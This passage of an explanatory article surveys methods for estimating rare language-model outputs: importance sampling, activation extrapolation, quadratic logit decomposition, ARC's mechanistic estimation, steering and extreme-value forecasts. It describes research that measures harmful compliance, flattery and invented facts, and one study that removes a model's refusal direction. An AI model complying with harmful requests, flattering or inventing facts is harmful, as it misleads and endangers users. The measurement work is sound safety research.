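where the sum includes only the inputs that produce the token. Suppose a model writes the token only when two particular words fill the first two positions, and each word has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true rate is one in a million. If the altered distribution draws each of these words half the time, a quarter of the inputs produce the token. Each of them has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With 65,536 runs, its standard error is below 1%.

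The hard part is finding a good altered distribution. Wu and Hilton tried two ways. One uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and favours the helpful ones:

S(token at position i) ∝ P(token at position i) · exp(g/T)

Here g is the estimated rise and T sets how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. Because the method treats each position separately, it can miss tokens that work only in combination. The other method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, is a random walk through whole inputs. It proposes changes to the input and accepts or rejects them so that, in the long run, it visits inputs with a high target logit more often.

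Both ways can miss some of the inputs that produce the token. Suppose a second, equally rare pair of words also produces it, so the true rate is two in a million. If the search misses this pair, the altered distribution draws it about once in four million inputs. In 98% of attempts, the estimate will then be about one in a million, half the true rate. The method is still unbiased, but only because the other 2% of attempts give estimates that are much too high.

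### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the final activations or logits, and computes how much of that distribution lies in the region where the token would have the highest logit. It doesn't search for inputs that produce the token.

The simplest version uses one number per input, the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. The model writes the target when this margin is above zero. Suppose that over 65,536 inputs the margin has a mean of −9.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then 9.5/2 = 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and if the margin follows a Gaussian distribution,

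p = probability of exceeding the mean by 4.75 standard deviations ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶

The highest margin in the sample would typically be about −1, so the method estimates the rate of an output that never occurred in the sample. If the Gaussian assumption is right, the standard error is about 7% of the estimated rate. Plain sampling would need about 200 million runs to match that precision.

But the assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that for 1% of inputs the margin has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 2. This raises the overall standard deviation only from 2 to 2.01, and the Gaussian estimate becomes 1.2 in a million. The true rate is 8.7 in a million, because most of the hits now come from the unusual 1%:

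0.99 × (1.0 × 10⁻⁶) + 0.01 × (7.7 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻⁶

The estimate is seven times too low, and the sample may well contain no sign of the error, because the expected number of hits in 65,536 inputs is only 0.57. More samples would make the fitted mean and standard deviation more precise, but the estimate would converge to the wrong value. They would help only if there were enough of them to count hits directly.

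Wu and Hilton's stronger version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), makes a weaker assumption. It

1. records the final activation vector for each of n inputs;
2. "whitens" the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable;
3. splits each vector into a part a, along a direction that leads towards the target token, and a remainder b;
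4. combines every a with every b, and computes the share of these combinations that produce the target.

From 65,536 inputs this gives 65,536² combinations, or about 4.3 billion, the same as the number of inputs used to measure the true rates. Suppose the model produces the token only when a and b are both extreme, and each is extreme in 1 input out of 1,000. About 66 values of a and 66 of b qualify, so about 4,300 of the 4.3 billion combinations produce the token, and the estimate is one in a million. This is correct if a and b are independent, but the true rate is zero if the two extremes never occur in the same input. Whitening removes correlation between the parts, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other in the tails.

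### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

which is zero for a correct estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The loss therefore punishes underestimates more heavily, which makes sense if missing a dangerous behaviour is worse than a false alarm.

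Importance sampling did best by this measure, followed by QLD and then the Gaussian fit to the margin. All of them beat plain sampling. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions and responding more to combinations of tokens.

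The ranking depends partly on a correction that wouldn't be available in practice. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first transformed each method's estimates with a·x^c + b, fitting the constants to the known rates of other tokens. A method that finds no suitable input then gets the estimate b instead of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this step, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Both importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never gave zero, but it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

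Their own method also works on activations. It draws a population of vectors from a fitted distribution and discards those with the lowest margins, which sets a threshold. It then copies the remaining vectors and moves the copies slightly at random, keeping them above that threshold. It repeats these steps with higher thresholds until the target token is the top-scoring one. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each level, so if a tenth are kept at each of six levels, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better.

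Parulekar and Liu fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate because comparable settings with a Gaussian had a median loss about five times as high during tuning. They still attribute some severe underestimates, mainly for hexadecimal inputs, to fitted tails that don't match the real ones. Even with accurate tails, activation methods can go wrong because a vector that produces the token may not correspond to any possible input.

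None of the methods is precise. Parulekar and Liu report that the size of the error had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000.

### Estimates without samples

ARC has since moved towards estimates that use a network's weights and no sampled outputs, and it calls such methods mechanistic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this shift in 2025. The guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. By that standard, QLD and the Gaussian fit aren't mechanistic, because they infer the tails from a sample.

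*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the main result so far, for plain feed-forward networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means and covariances of the activations and some higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian. For a single ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, which can easily be calculated without sampling. In a whole network the distributions become too complicated to track exactly, so the method keeps only the terms up to a chosen order.

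They tested the method on rare events by estimating how often an output unit's value exceeds a threshold in networks 256 units wide. The method computes this rate from the network's internals, without counting occurrences. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. It beat sampling and all the other baselines for probabilities down to about one in 57 million.

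Nobody has extended the result to a trained language model. The accuracy guarantees hold for random weights, and the most detailed version of the method already did worse than sampling in networks with eight hidden layers. Training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't take into account. ARC hopes to identify this structure by monitoring training, but *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example. There is also no formula for the distribution of real prompts. ARC would estimate that distribution from examples, but has spent little time working out how.

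The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation methods, though still for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the example of GPT-5.6 solving randomly generated maths problems, where the only way to learn the model's success rate is to run it and count the successes. The same post puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

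### Rates for whole responses

Other researchers still sample, but use activations to make sampling more efficient. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a fixed prompt, so the randomness comes from the sampler. They add a steering vector, similar to a persona vector, to the activations so that harmful responses become common. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

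The same method could estimate how often a model mentions goblins. If a steered model mentions them in 10% of its replies to a prompt, and those replies have an average weight of 0.01, the original model's rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. Steering makes the replies common enough to count, and the weights correct for its effect on the rate.

Steering too strongly makes the method unreliable, because the steered model's responses become so unlike the original's that a few large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' predictions, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested flattery and invented facts, with 20 prompts for each. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the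 two.

The rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one case, the estimated rate of harmful responses from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after a rewording that kept the meaning. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, but it shows that the rate for one prompt is a poor estimate of the rate in normal use. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work estimate rates over realistic prompts. The method also requires access to the model's weights and another language model to judge every response.

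Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use a second model in a different way. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the direction for refusing requests removed, and mixed their logits:

logits(α) = α · original + (1 − α) · altered

At α = 0 the mixture complies with most harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the original model. In between, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line gives one in 100,000 at α = 1. This is again an extrapolation, and Pernice and Aranguri note that the linear trend may not hold elsewhere.

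The saving of up to a factor of 30 in their title is for distinguishing prompts that produced compliance at least once in 100,000 responses from prompts that never did. A method can sort prompts well and still misestimate their compliance rates by a constant factor. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples from the altered model without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues found useful.

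### Forecasts from smaller tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability of a bad response to each prompt in a small test, then forecast the highest such probability among many more prompts. They use a result from extreme value theory, which suggests that −ln(highest probability) falls as a power of the number of prompts. For example, if this value is 16 for 100 prompts and 8 for 1,000, it halves with every tenfold increase in prompts, so it should be 4 for 10,000 and 2 for 100,000. The highest probability would then rise from about one in nine million for 100 prompts to e⁻² ≈ 14% for 100,000.

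The tests used Claude models and prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. In a broader set of tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts instead of using only the ten highest. As in the Gaussian example, a curve that fits most of the data well can badly underestimate the extremes.

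These forecasts use output probabilities, not activations, and most of them are for one exact sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas. The forecast of the highest probability also does not measure how common a property is, because one very susceptible prompt can determine the maximum even when the average rate is low.

### From one token to a property of a text or image

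For a single next token, a simple rule applied to the final activations determines whether the model chooses it. But the word "goblin" can appear anywhere in a reply, so the expected number of mentions is the sum of the word's probabilities at every position. If that probability is one in 500,000 at each of 500 positions, the model mentions a goblin on average once per 1,000 replies. These probabilities depend on the preceding text, which includes what the model has already written, and no known formula gives the distribution of those texts. A playful tone has no single word whose probabilities could be added up, and a woman's face in a generated image similarly depends on many pixels and many denoising steps.

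Many over-generated properties are common enough to measure by counting. If 70% of a generator's faces are women's, 1,000 labelled images give the share to within about 3 percentage points, without extrapolation. Rare-output methods would be most useful for something like the goblins, but they aren't precise enough yet. Use of "goblin" rose by a factor of 2.75 after the launch of GPT-5.1, while Parulekar and Liu report estimates that are typically off by a factor of at least 4. Comparing estimates for the same word in two versions of a model might cancel part of the error, if the method is off by a similar factor in both.
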